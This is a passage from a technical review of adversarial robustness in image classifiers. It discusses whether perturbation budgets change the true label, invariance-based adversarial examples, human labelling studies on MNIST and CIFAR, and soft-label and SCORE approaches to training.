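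When Fort enforced the 8/255 limit correctly, the defence kept a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Some of the attacks that still succeeded also seemed to change what people saw. In November 2024, Fort showed a lecture audience two of the altered images with a short list of possible labels. Most of the audience called a house a road and the sea a mountain, as the model had.

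This is a demonstration rather than an experiment, because Fort chose the two images, didn't report how many people answered, and limited their options. With limited options, people who can't identify a picture may choose the label that best fits its colours. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with networks depended heavily on the choice of images and answer options. When they controlled for these and other details, agreement fell almost to chance.

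Their criticism applies more to the forced-choice experiments in which neither answer was correct than to Bartoldson and colleagues' study, where the judges could always choose the original label or one of nine other options. The forced-choice experiments can show that a perturbation influences people, but not that people would have given the target label on their own.

### Why stronger models fail on more changed labels

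The failures a benchmark counts include both genuine mistakes and invalid images, and the mix depends on the model. An ordinary model makes genuine mistakes almost everywhere around a source image, so an attack can find one by adding a faint pattern that means nothing to people, without making a horse look like a dog. Adversarial training removes many of these easy mistakes, so a larger share of the images that still change the model's answer would also change a person's.

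In the extreme case, every failure would be an invalid image, as with the perfect classifier in the earlier one-dimensional example.

Invalid images could quickly distort CIFAR-10 scores as models improve. At a robust accuracy of 73.71%, they make up about 28% of the failures. If a better model failed on the same number of invalid images, they would make up 48% of its failures at 85% robust accuracy and 73% at 90%. The number of invalid images a model fails on would vary from model to model, but the fewer genuine mistakes a model makes, the more its remaining errors depend on the benchmark's labels.

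Robust models also seem to rely more on features that people can see. The changes that make an ordinary network answer "dog" usually look like noise. To get that answer from a robust network, an attack often has to add something like a snout or fur, because noise doesn't change the network's answer. This would explain why Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on networks with the same architecture had such different effects on people. Sharif and colleagues attacked a robust network, which might help explain why the standard L∞ attack lowered people's accuracy in their study.

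But more adversarial training doesn't always increase the effect on people. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 10 disrupted people's answers less than those from the network trained with a budget of 3. Changing people's answers to the same extent as a robust network's also took perturbations about twice as large. Many attacks therefore fool the network well before they change the label people give, which fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that most of their network's failures were on valid images.

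The problem of invalid images hasn't grown much since 2024, because the best CIFAR-10 scores have barely changed. Bunzel reports 75.28% for a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, tested with AutoAttack. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the original network first, at 73.71%, because it also listed a stronger attack that reduced the modified version's score to 73.10%. On ImageNet, Bunzel reports 62.12% for the top model at 4/255. Bartoldson and colleagues expect some invalid images there too, but they didn't measure how many.

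### Robust models still disagree with people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found large disagreements between robust models and people about where one class ends and another begins. We would expect the two to agree if robust models rely on features that people use.

They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. They made the pictures with BigGAN, a network that generates images resembling those in ImageNet, rather than altering photographs. They adjusted BigGAN's input until one classifier labelled the result "lion", for example, and the other labelled it "race car". They produced 1,008 such pictures, using eight classes and every pair of classifiers.

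Sixty people each saw 168 of the pictures, with no time limit, and each picture was judged by ten people. For each picture, they chose between the two classifiers' answers and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. A person's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine about 86% of the time, so most of the pictures looked more like one class than the other.

Each picture was designed to make two of the four classifiers disagree, and a person's answer always matched exactly one of them, so the average match rate across the four had to be 50%. The individual rates ranged from 48.6% to 51.3%, so none of the classifiers did much better than the others. If one had closely matched human judgement, it would have agreed with people in most of its disagreements with other classifiers.

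The comparison with other models doesn't have this built-in limit. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more classifiers from RobustBench that weren't used to make the pictures. These matched an individual person's answer 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, those with higher robust accuracy didn't match people's answers noticeably more often.

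The pictures came from a search for disagreement, so these percentages don't measure how often robust models and people disagree about ordinary photographs. They also aren't direct evidence about labels within the usual budgets, because the pictures weren't small changes to labelled photographs and had no norm limit. Adversarial training gives a model direct guidance only on inputs close to its training images, and Reznik and colleagues searched outside that range.

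The study therefore doesn't change the count of invalid CIFAR-10 images, but it limits the explanation for them. Robust models share enough visual features with people that an attack on the models sometimes changes what people see. But the models don't in general share people's boundaries between classes, and the study provides no evidence that models with higher robust accuracy come closer to those boundaries. An attack that fools a highly robust model may have changed the true label or found a mistake that only the model would make.

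Checking the answer with a second robust model wouldn't show which of these had happened. On Reznik and colleagues' pictures, pairs of the 17 additional models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. Researchers still have to show the images to people to find out how many of a model's failures are invalid.

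## What happens when a model is trained to ignore changes that alter the label?

A benchmark can also count a model's wrong answer as correct, if it keeps the old label after an attack has changed the true one. Adversarial training and certified defences encourage such answers, because both reward a model for giving the source image's label to every image in the ε-ball. If the ball contains images whose true label differs from the source's, a defence that works as intended teaches the model to misclassify them.

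### Errors in which the model's answer stays the same

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, called such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples, because the model's answer doesn't vary when it should. Tramèr and colleagues later added a size limit. In their version, $x$ is a source image that the model classifies correctly, and $x^*$ is an invariance-based adversarial example if

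$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot, \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, which changes only the model's answer, an invariance-based one changes only the answer people give. People have to see a new class in the image, so a digit that has only become unreadable doesn't count.

The 2018 experiments did not limit the size of the changes to an image. Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that turns a photograph's pixels into an equally long list of numbers and uses only 1,000 of them, as scores for the 1,000 classes. The full list keeps all the information in the photograph, so the researchers could run the network backwards. They joined the 1,000 scores from one photograph to the remaining numbers from another and converted the new list back into pixels. The result looked like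 the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first.

This network classified images reasonably well, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50, a standard network. The researchers also attacked a larger standard network, which can't run backwards. They adjusted an image's pixels until the network's scores for it matched the scores for a different photograph, and the results were similar.

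They attribute part of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a network for getting the label right but not for using all the evidence in the picture. To demonstrate this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the label. A standard network made no mistakes on the training set but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the extra pixel. They also tried a modified loss that penalises a network for leaving information about the class in the numbers it ignores. In their reversible network, this reduced the error on the same test from 57.1% to 34.7%.

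Without a limit on the size of the change, the two kinds of adversarial example overlap. When a network labels a picture of a dog "goose", the picture is an ordinary adversarial example if the attacker started from a dog, and an invariance-based one if the attacker started from a goose. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the attacker wouldn't have to alter anything, because any ordinary digit that the model misclassifies as an 8 would count as an invariance-based example for every 8 in the test set. Their limit rules this out and restricts the search to the balls in which a defence is supposed to be reliable.

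### The smallest change that alters the label

For a source image $x$ with label $y$, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest change that moves it into another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\,\{\, \|r\| \;:\; \mathcal{O}(x + r) \notin \{y, \bot\} \,\}$$

If the budget is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the ball contains no image of another class, though it may contain unreadable images. Otherwise, it contains at least one image that people would put in another class.

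The researchers illustrate the difficulty with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. They replaced the bird with a pineapple, which changed the image by an L2 distance of 19. When they instead added random noise of the same L2 size to the original photograph, the goldfinch was still easy to recognise. They did the same with a hermit crab, which they replaced with a strawberry at an L2 distance of 22.

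No L2 budget requires a model to classify both the noisy goldfinch and the pineapple correctly. The pineapple shows that $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is at most 19 for the goldfinch photograph. With a budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the noisy goldfinch lies outside the ball, so a model can have a perfect score and still misclassify it. With a budget of 19, both altered pictures are in the ball, so a model that meets the training objective labels both "goldfinch", which is wrong for the pineapple.

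Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the same work, give an example in which the change that alters the label is the smaller one. Noise with an L2 size of 24.3 is almost invisible in a photograph of a tennis ball, while replacing the ball with a strawberry is a change of only 23.2. They note that the label is somewhat ambiguous because the photograph shows two objects. This can happen in any dataset with small objects, since an attacker can cover a small object by changing relatively few pixels.

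The pairs show that researchers can't make a model robust to all harmless changes simply by enlarging the ball. They aren't evidence that today's robust ImageNet models would call the pineapple a goldfinch, because all these changes are much larger than the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

### A distance that always agreed with people would be a classifier

A better measure of distance might seem to solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle if every image is closer to all the images that share its label than to any image with a different label. In symbols, whenever $\mathcal{O}(x) = \mathcal{O}(x_1) \neq \mathcal{O}(x_2)$,

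$$\text{dist}(x, x_1) < \text{dist}(x, x_2)$$

This condition is very demanding. Ordinary distance fails it even in the earlier example where a number's label is its sign, because 0.04 is closer to −0.03 than to 0.9. Any norm fails in the same way where two classes meet.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Suppose somebody has an aligned distance for handwritten digits and one labelled example of each digit. They can classify a new image by measuring its distance to each of the ten examples and copying the label of the nearest one. This nearest-neighbour classifier is always correct, because an aligned distance puts every image that shares the new image's label closer to it than any image that doesn't.

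Conversely, a researcher with a perfect classifier could build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Either tool is therefore enough to build the other, and someone who had a perfect classifier would not need to copy labels from nearby images.

The usual norms are a long way from alignment on photographs. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, tested nearest-neighbour classifiers that could search the whole training set instead of one example per class:

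| Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 82.2% | 27.1% | 11.2% |
| L2 | 96.9% | 35.5% | 17.6% |
| L∞ | 78.9% | 18.2% | 4.5% |

On CIFAR-10, random guessing would give 10%. Park and colleagues use these results to dispute Yang and colleagues' claim that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict. The low accuracy doesn't refute Yang and colleagues' theorem, because their proof compares an input with every image that could belong to a class, which they note is different from searching a finite training set. It does show that pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

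The lemma rules out an easy way to build a distance that matches human judgment everywhere, but copying labels only requires a radius around each source image within which the label doesn't change.

### How people read the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the budgets used on MNIST exceed $\varepsilon^*(x)$. They altered digits without using any model, so that they could test many models with one set of human labels.

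For each source digit, their program searched training images of other digits. It rotated them by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, and slanted and resized them, then picked a version close to the source. The aim was to find, for example, a 3 that lay almost exactly on top of a given 8.

The next step depended on the norm. For L0, the program grouped the pixels that differed substantially into regions and tried copying different combinations of regions into the source. A separate network trained to generate digits scored how convincing each result was. Removing unnecessary changes this way halved the number of altered pixels, to about 26 on average for the images that changed people's answers. For L∞, the program moved every pixel towards the other digit as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that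 enforced the limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw an image gave it the same new label. Everybody agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Images | Budget | Share with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 0% |
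| L0, automated | about 26 pixels on average | 55% |
| L∞, automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| L∞, handmade | 0.3 | 26% |
| L∞, automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| L∞, handmade | 0.4 | 88% |

Two of these figures may be a little high. According to the text of the 2019 version, people reached 70% agreement on a new label for only 48 of the L0 images and 14 of the L∞ images at 0.3, although its table also gives 55% and 21%. The higher figures may include images for which the new label got the most votes but less than 70% agreement.

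The large difference between the handmade images at 0.3 and at 0.4 probably comes from how faint the new strokes have to be. If blank paper is 0 and full ink is 1, a budget of 0.3 lets an attacker draw a new stroke at 0.3 and fade an old one to 0.7, which leaves the old digit much darker than the additions. At 0.4, new strokes can reach 0.4 and old ones fade to 0.6, so people may read both as part of the same digit.

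At MNIST's standard budget of 0.3, the label-preservation assumption fails for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the source digits. This is a minimum, because both the program and the person editing by hand may have missed more effective changes.

### A correct proof with the wrong labels

The researchers then gave several models the automatically generated images that people had relabelled, and checked how often each agreed with the new label. The table compares this with ordinary robust accuracy, which uses the source image's label. Binary-ABS is a defence that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit.

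| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The two defences score far better than the undefended model by the usual measure, and far worse against people's new labels. The samples are small, with 21 relabelled images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, so the undefended model's 33% at 0.3 represents only seven images. But the pattern also held for L0, where the undefended model agreed with people on 80% of the relabelled images and the five defended models on 27% to 58%.

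Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 can cause this failure. An attacker who can move each pixel by almost 0.5 can fade the ink of a 1 to 0.51 and add the remaining strokes of a 4 at 0.49. People see a grey 4, but a model that rounds first receives the original 1, because the new strokes disappear and the old ones return to full ink. Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper includes pairs of images like this, which look quite different to people but become identical after rounding.

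Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often a network agreed with people on the relabelled images. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% against ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on relabelled images of that size. Training had made it insensitive to real changes larger than those it was protected against. They report some increase in vulnerability even for training budgets below 0.1. A small budget can therefore keep the benchmark's labels correct and still make a model worse on images changed by more than that budget.

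The strongest result concerns a certified defence that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) presented in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. They calculated the range of values that each part of a network could produce if every pixel changed by up to the budget, and trained the network so that the correct label would score highest throughout that range. At a budget of 0.4, they reported a verified error of 12.06%, so their proof covers about 88% of the test digits. Tramèr and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 87% for the model they tested.

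On all 100 automated images at 0.4, this model gave the source's label 96% of the time, as we would expect from its certificate, but it matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as good as guessing.

These figures are close to the attack's failure rates. People changed their answer on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so the attack failed on 63% and 12%. When people changed their answer, the model hardly ever gave the new label, so nearly all the agreement came from images on which the attack had failed.

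The proof is correct, but it covers only the model's answer, so describing the result as 87% accuracy under attack is a mistake. The source digits for the handmade images were a random sample, and most of them have an image within the budget that people label differently and the model gets wrong. If we score by true labels, the model's robust accuracy at 0.4 is probably no higher than about 12%, although a sample of 50 leaves a margin of error of several points.

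### Why these models still do well on the test set

A model can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still classify ordinary digits correctly, because the dataset doesn't contain the digits in between. MNIST's digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large version of the dataset wouldn't include the altered images they made.

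The distances between classes support this. At a budget of 0.4, the balls around two digits overlap if the digits are less than 0.8 apart in L∞. Yang and colleagues found that the closest pair of MNIST training digits with different labels is 0.737 apart, so their balls overlap. But Park and colleagues report that the smallest distance between two classes is 0.927 on average, so most balls around differently labelled digits don't touch. A model can therefore give nearly every training digit's label to the whole ball around it without contradicting another training digit's label.

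That explains how a model can fit the training set, but not why it also does well on new digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to "overly robust features" in the data, which predict the label within the dataset and are hard for an attacker to change, but don't determine what people see. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. It is a poor guide to whether a drawing is an 8 in general, but in MNIST it is a fairly good clue, and it withstands L∞ changes of 0.4.

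They make the idea precise with an artificial problem, simplified here to two numbers per input. The first number is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1. Its sign matches the label barely more than half the time among all possible inputs, but about 95% of the time in the dataset, which people have collected and cleaned up.

If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.99, a model that uses only the first number has a robust accuracy of zero, because the attacker can always reverse that number's sign. A model that uses only the second number has a robust accuracy of about 95%, because a change of 0.99 can't turn 1 into a negative number. But reversing the first number's sign also changes the true label, so the first model is right every time, while the attacker can make the second model wrong on every input. Training for robust accuracy against changes this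 large selects the second model, and the problem wouldn't show up on an ordinary test set drawn from the same data.

This suggests adding training examples in which the misleading clue no longer works. Tramèr and colleagues tried data augmentation, training on altered copies of the images with their labels unchanged. They rotated and shifted each digit slightly before adding the L∞ perturbation. As they expected, this made robustness at large budgets harder to achieve, because the moved digits fill some of the gaps between classes. The resulting models agreed with people more often on the relabelled images, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

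### Do photographs behave like digits?

The direct evidence comes from one very simple dataset, MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist large perturbations, and they expected the same trade-off on other datasets once such models existed. The attack is also unusually easy on MNIST, because a program can lay one digit over another on the plain background, and a single stroke can change the class. A similar program couldn't easily turn an image of a horse into one of a lorry with a perturbation of at most 8/255.

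Photographs show some signs of the problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a pattern of size 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. They also mention two CIFAR-10 defences that aim for robustness at 32/255, a size at which other researchers had gradually changed images of one class into another. At the usual 8/255, the invalid CIFAR-10 images show that the ball can contain images whose label has changed. But the model's answer changed on those images too, so they don't show how often a robust model wrongly keeps its old answer.

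In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) looked for this failure on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, without limiting how far an image could move from the source photograph. Their program starts with a photograph of, say, a goose and changes it step by step towards a photograph of a terrier. At each step it removes the part of the change that would affect the model's confidence in "goose". For about 1,000 ImageNet source photographs and five targets each, the program produced pictures that look very much like the target but the model still assigns to the source's class.

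To compare models, they took a source photograph and two of these final pictures, and measured each model's confidence in the source's class across mixtures of the three. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 0.56. A version with adversarial training at 4/255 averaged 0.83, even though it was less confident about the source photographs. Adversarial training therefore seems to have made this network less responsive to changes far larger than any in its training.

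The result for a second type of network, a vision transformer, was less clear. Adversarial training lowered its average confidence from 0.68 to 0.59, and the program's final pictures kept visible traces of the source. The researchers also had no human labels for the mixtures, some of which may not clearly show anything. The study makes it plausible that the effect on MNIST extends to photographs, but it doesn't measure how often a robust model is wrong inside its own ball.

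Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied a related failure by reversing the usual rule. The perturbation had to be larger than a set L2 size, and the model had to keep its correct answer. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network still gave every image its original label, with almost complete confidence, at L2 sizes up to about 16. That is roughly nine times the largest L2 size allowed by the usual budget of 8/255.

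Five people labelled some of the images in a pilot study, with 260 judgements in total:

| Minimum L2 size | Network's accuracy | People's accuracy | People who couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 7% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 11% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 78% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 83% |

At the largest sizes, most people saw no recognisable object, so the oracle would return ⊥. These images therefore aren't invariance-based adversarial examples in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. A classifier that must choose one of ten classes has no correct answer, and the original label is no worse than the other nine. The network's near-certainty is a more serious fault, because a system that checks confidence to catch bad inputs would accept all these images. A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of ordinary images caught every one until Borji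 adjusted the attack to evade it.

Adversarial training didn't help. A network with 45% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks kept its original answer on all the heavily altered images. The undefended network had also done so on 100% of them, and since that rate couldn't go any higher, this test couldn't have shown whether adversarial training makes the problem worse.

### Training against both failures

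If a model has learned to ignore changes that alter the label, developers could train it on images with such changes and the correct new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They generated altered digits with Tramèr and colleagues' program, had ten people label 500 of them, and used the most common answer as the label for each. They tested their networks on ordinary attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and on digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand.

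| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attacks | Label-changing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing images | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on the label-changing images by 22 percentage points, which confirms the earlier finding with newly trained networks. Adding the label-changing images afterwards recovered some of that accuracy, but the network lost much of its resistance to ordinary attacks. Training on both kinds of images together gave a better balance, although the network still resisted ordinary attacks less well than the adversarially trained network and was less accurate on label-changing images than the normally trained one.

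The best network depends on the attacks it will face. If a share $\psi$ of the attacks alter the label and the rest are ordinary, the combined accuracy of the network trained on both is $71.0\,\psi + 79.0\,(1-\psi)$. That network beats the others when $\psi is between about 0.43 and 0.90. Adversarial training alone is better below that range, and ordinary training is better above it. Nobody has a good estimate of $\psi$ for a real system. An attacker who wants a digit misread may not care which kind of error they cause, and could choose the kind the network handles worst.

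The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues gave the 500 images their source labels instead, the adversarially trained network's accuracy on label-changing images fell from 57.9% to 28.0%. The accuracy of a network with ordinary training dropped to 7.9% on unaltered digits. That is worse than random guessing, so outdated labels on some of the 500 images may not be the whole explanation.

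The experiment is small, with one network design, one program for making the altered images and about 100 test images for each kind of attack. Results also fluctuated during training. At one point, the network trained on both kinds reached 87% on ordinary attacks and 76% on label-changing images, much better than its final scores, but the researchers picked that point after seeing the results. They suggest trying more altered images and larger networks next. People would have to label many of those images, and recording only the most common answer would not show how much they disagreed.

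## How should training treat images whose label has become uncertain?

After a large perturbation to an image, people may keep its original label, agree on a new one, or no longer agree on any. Adversarial training always uses the original label, which is right only in the first case.

As an image is gradually altered, it can keep its label at first, then become uncertain, and finally look like a different class. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ limit of 0.125, or about 32/255. The altered images often look like members of another class. When the researchers blended an altered image with its source in varying proportions, one class turned smoothly into the other. An even blend is only half as far from the source, about 16/255, and people may well disagree about what it shows.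 This evidence comes from the researchers' own viewing, but they wrote that training against such large changes would be impossible because the changes can alter the true class.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal defence that keeps an altered image's original label where people would keep it, switches where they would switch, and has no required answer where they can't assign a label. Training this way would require people to judge every altered image. People can check a benchmark once and remove its invalid images, but adversarial training generates a new set of images on every pass through the data. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 110 passes, a typical number in the paper's experiments, that comes to 5.5 million images. Every practical remedy therefore replaces human judgement with something a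 computer can calculate.

### When 90% becomes 55%

Suppose 90% of people call a source image a dog and the rest call it a cat. After an attack, only 55% still call it a dog.

| | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers, source image | 90% | 10% |
| People's answers, altered image | 55% | 45% |
| Label used in training | 100% | 0% |

A common measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences:

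$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |P(k) - Q(k)|$$

The distance between people's answers for the two images is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35$. The training label is 0.10 from people's answers for the source image and 0.45 from their answers for the altered one.

"Dog" is still the most common answer, so checking only the majority label would reveal no problem. But the usual training loss is $-\ln$ of the probability the model gives to the assigned label. A model that matches people by giving "dog" a probability of 55% has a loss of 0.60, while one that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore pushes the model towards near-certainty about an image that divides people almost evenly.

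### Copied labels as hidden noise

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) treats this mismatch as label noise, meaning wrong labels in a training set. It models an image's true label as a random draw from its label probabilities, so even the 55% image has a true label, whereas the labelling oracle might return ⊥ for it.

To see how a mismatch produces wrong labels, imagine 100 photographs like the one above, 90 labelled "dog" and 10 labelled "cat". After the attack, correct labels would be split about 55 to 45. At least 35 of the copied labels must then be wrong, because no smaller number of corrections turns the first split into the second. Dong and colleagues' lemma generalises this. For a training set of $N$ images, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of wrong labels $p_e$ satisfies

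$$p_e \;\ge\; \text{average TV distance} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where the distance is between the assigned and true label probabilities for each image. The last term allows for chance. For 50,000 images and 95% confidence it is only about 0.006, so an attack that shifts a tenth of the probability on every image is equivalent to roughly 10% wrong labels.

The paper also derives a lower bound on the noise that an attack creates. Its main term grows with the budget and the ambiguity of the source images. The bound subtracts a second term that grows with the square of the budget, so it is informative only when the budget is fairly small.

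One paper uses label noise to explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as training continues, although the model keeps improving on its training images. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 47.35% to 41.42% by the end of training. A network can fit wrong labels only by memorising the images that carry them, which doesn't help it with new images.

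Two experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers altered 5,000 training images once, by up to 16/255, kept the old labels, and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. It overfitted noticeably, while a network trained on the unaltered images didn't. Random noise of up to 80/255, strong enough to cause a similar test error, didn't produce overfitting either, so harder images alone don't seem to be the cause. In the second, which used very long training runs, the robust error of a large network started to fall again after about 1,000 passes. Researchers had seen this pattern in ordinary training, often with many wrong labels.

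However, these experiments infer that labels are wrong from how networks behave, not from people's answers, and more recent work suggests other causes. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) shuffled the labels of training images that it classed as unlearnable, and robust test accuracy followed the same curve as with the correct labels. This suggests that memorising these images lowers robust test accuracy whether or not their labels are right.

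Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, also blame memorisation. They found that adversarially trained networks fit the hardest training images only by memorising their labels, and memorise more as the budget grows. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise reports that overfitting is slight at 2/255 and worse at larger budgets, but explains it through the features networks learn for each class. Several explanations fit the budget's effect, so it is weak evidence for any one of them.

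### Softer labels

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to replace the copied label with probabilities:

1. Train a first network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each altered image, and use a setting called the temperature, $T$, to make them more or less confident.
3. Blend them with the original label, giving the network's probabilities a weight of $\lambda$ and the label a weight of $1 - \lambda$.
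4. Choose the values of $T$ and $\lambda$ that best predict the labels of attacked images in a separate validation set.
5. Train a second network on altered images with the blended labels.

On CIFAR-10 this procedure gave $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. If the first network's adjusted answer for the altered dog were 50% dog, the new label would be $0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 60\%$ dog, much closer to people's 55% than the original 100% was. The second network's robust accuracy peaked at 49.05% and ended at 48.80%, so the drop from peak to end shrank from 5.93 percentage points to 0.25. On CIFAR-100 it shrank from 5.04 points to 0.12.

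The method assumes that the first network is uncertain about the same images as people are. Dong and colleagues prove a version of this, but their guarantee is useful only if a small number of balls can cover most of the training images, which is doubtful for photographs. Robust models also often disagree with people about the boundaries between classes. Step 4 has a similar weakness if the attacked validation images have copied labels, because the procedure then tunes the correction against the labels it is meant to correct.

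Label smoothing is simpler and doesn't need a first network. It takes some probability away from the assigned label and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Lee and colleagues smooth each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, which they estimate from the errors that models make on it during training. They propose this as an alternative to discarding hard images, because it's difficult to know how many to discard. They report better robustness across several datasets and training methods.

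Smoothing can match the share of people who see a dog without matching what the others see. With ten classes, spreading half of the probability evenly over all of them gives the altered dog a label of 55% dog and 5% for each other class. People also answer "dog" 55% of the time, but the other 45% of their answers are all "cat". The total variation distance between the smoothed label and people's answers is 0.40, only slightly better than the 0.45 for the original label.

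Researchers also smooth labels for reasons unrelated to human uncertainty. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) smooths labels less for hard classes and more for easy ones, to make robustness more equal across classes. That is nearly the reverse of Lee and colleagues' rule, although theirs applies to individual images. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports better robustness from modified labels. Better robustness is therefore not evidence that the new labels are closer to what people see.

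### A target that changes with the image

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the definition of robust error is at fault. Let $p(x)$ be the true label probabilities for an image, $q(x)$ the model's, and $D$ a measure of the mismatch between them. The usual error and their replacement, which they call SCORE, differ in one place:

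$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x^* \in B_\varepsilon(x)} D\big(p(x),\, q(x^*)\big) \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x^* \in B_\varepsilon(x)} D\big(p(x^*),\, q(x^*)\big)$$

The usual error is source-label error with probabilities in place of single labels, and SCORE is the matching version of true-label error.

Suppose a model exactly reproduces people's answers in the dog example. With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, this model has an error of at least 0.29 under the usual definition, because it answers 55% where the target is 90%, but its SCORE is zero. Pang and colleagues consider it a paradox that the true probabilities aren't an optimal model under the usual definition.

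Nobody knows $p(x^*)$ for real photographs, so developers can't minimise SCORE directly. But if $D$ is a true distance, such as total variation, the triangle inequality gives

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

where $C$ is the average, over source images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. The right-hand side shows why ordinary adversarial training helps at first, since lowering the usual error also lowers the limit on SCORE. The left-hand side shows how it can go too far. If the altered dog is the most extreme image in its ball, $C$ is 0.35 for that example. Training that reduces the usual error to 0.05 must leave a SCORE of at least 0.30, because the model still answers at least 85% "dog" where people answer 55%. In an artificial problem where the researchers could calculate $C$, SCORE began to rise at about the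 point where the usual error fell below it. They offer this as another possible explanation of robust overfitting.

Their practical method, which is less ambitious than the definition, keeps the source image's label as the target but replaces the KL divergence with squared error. If a model gives the assigned label a probability of 1%, the usual loss is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Squared error never exceeds 2, so an image that strongly contradicts its copied label has less influence on training.

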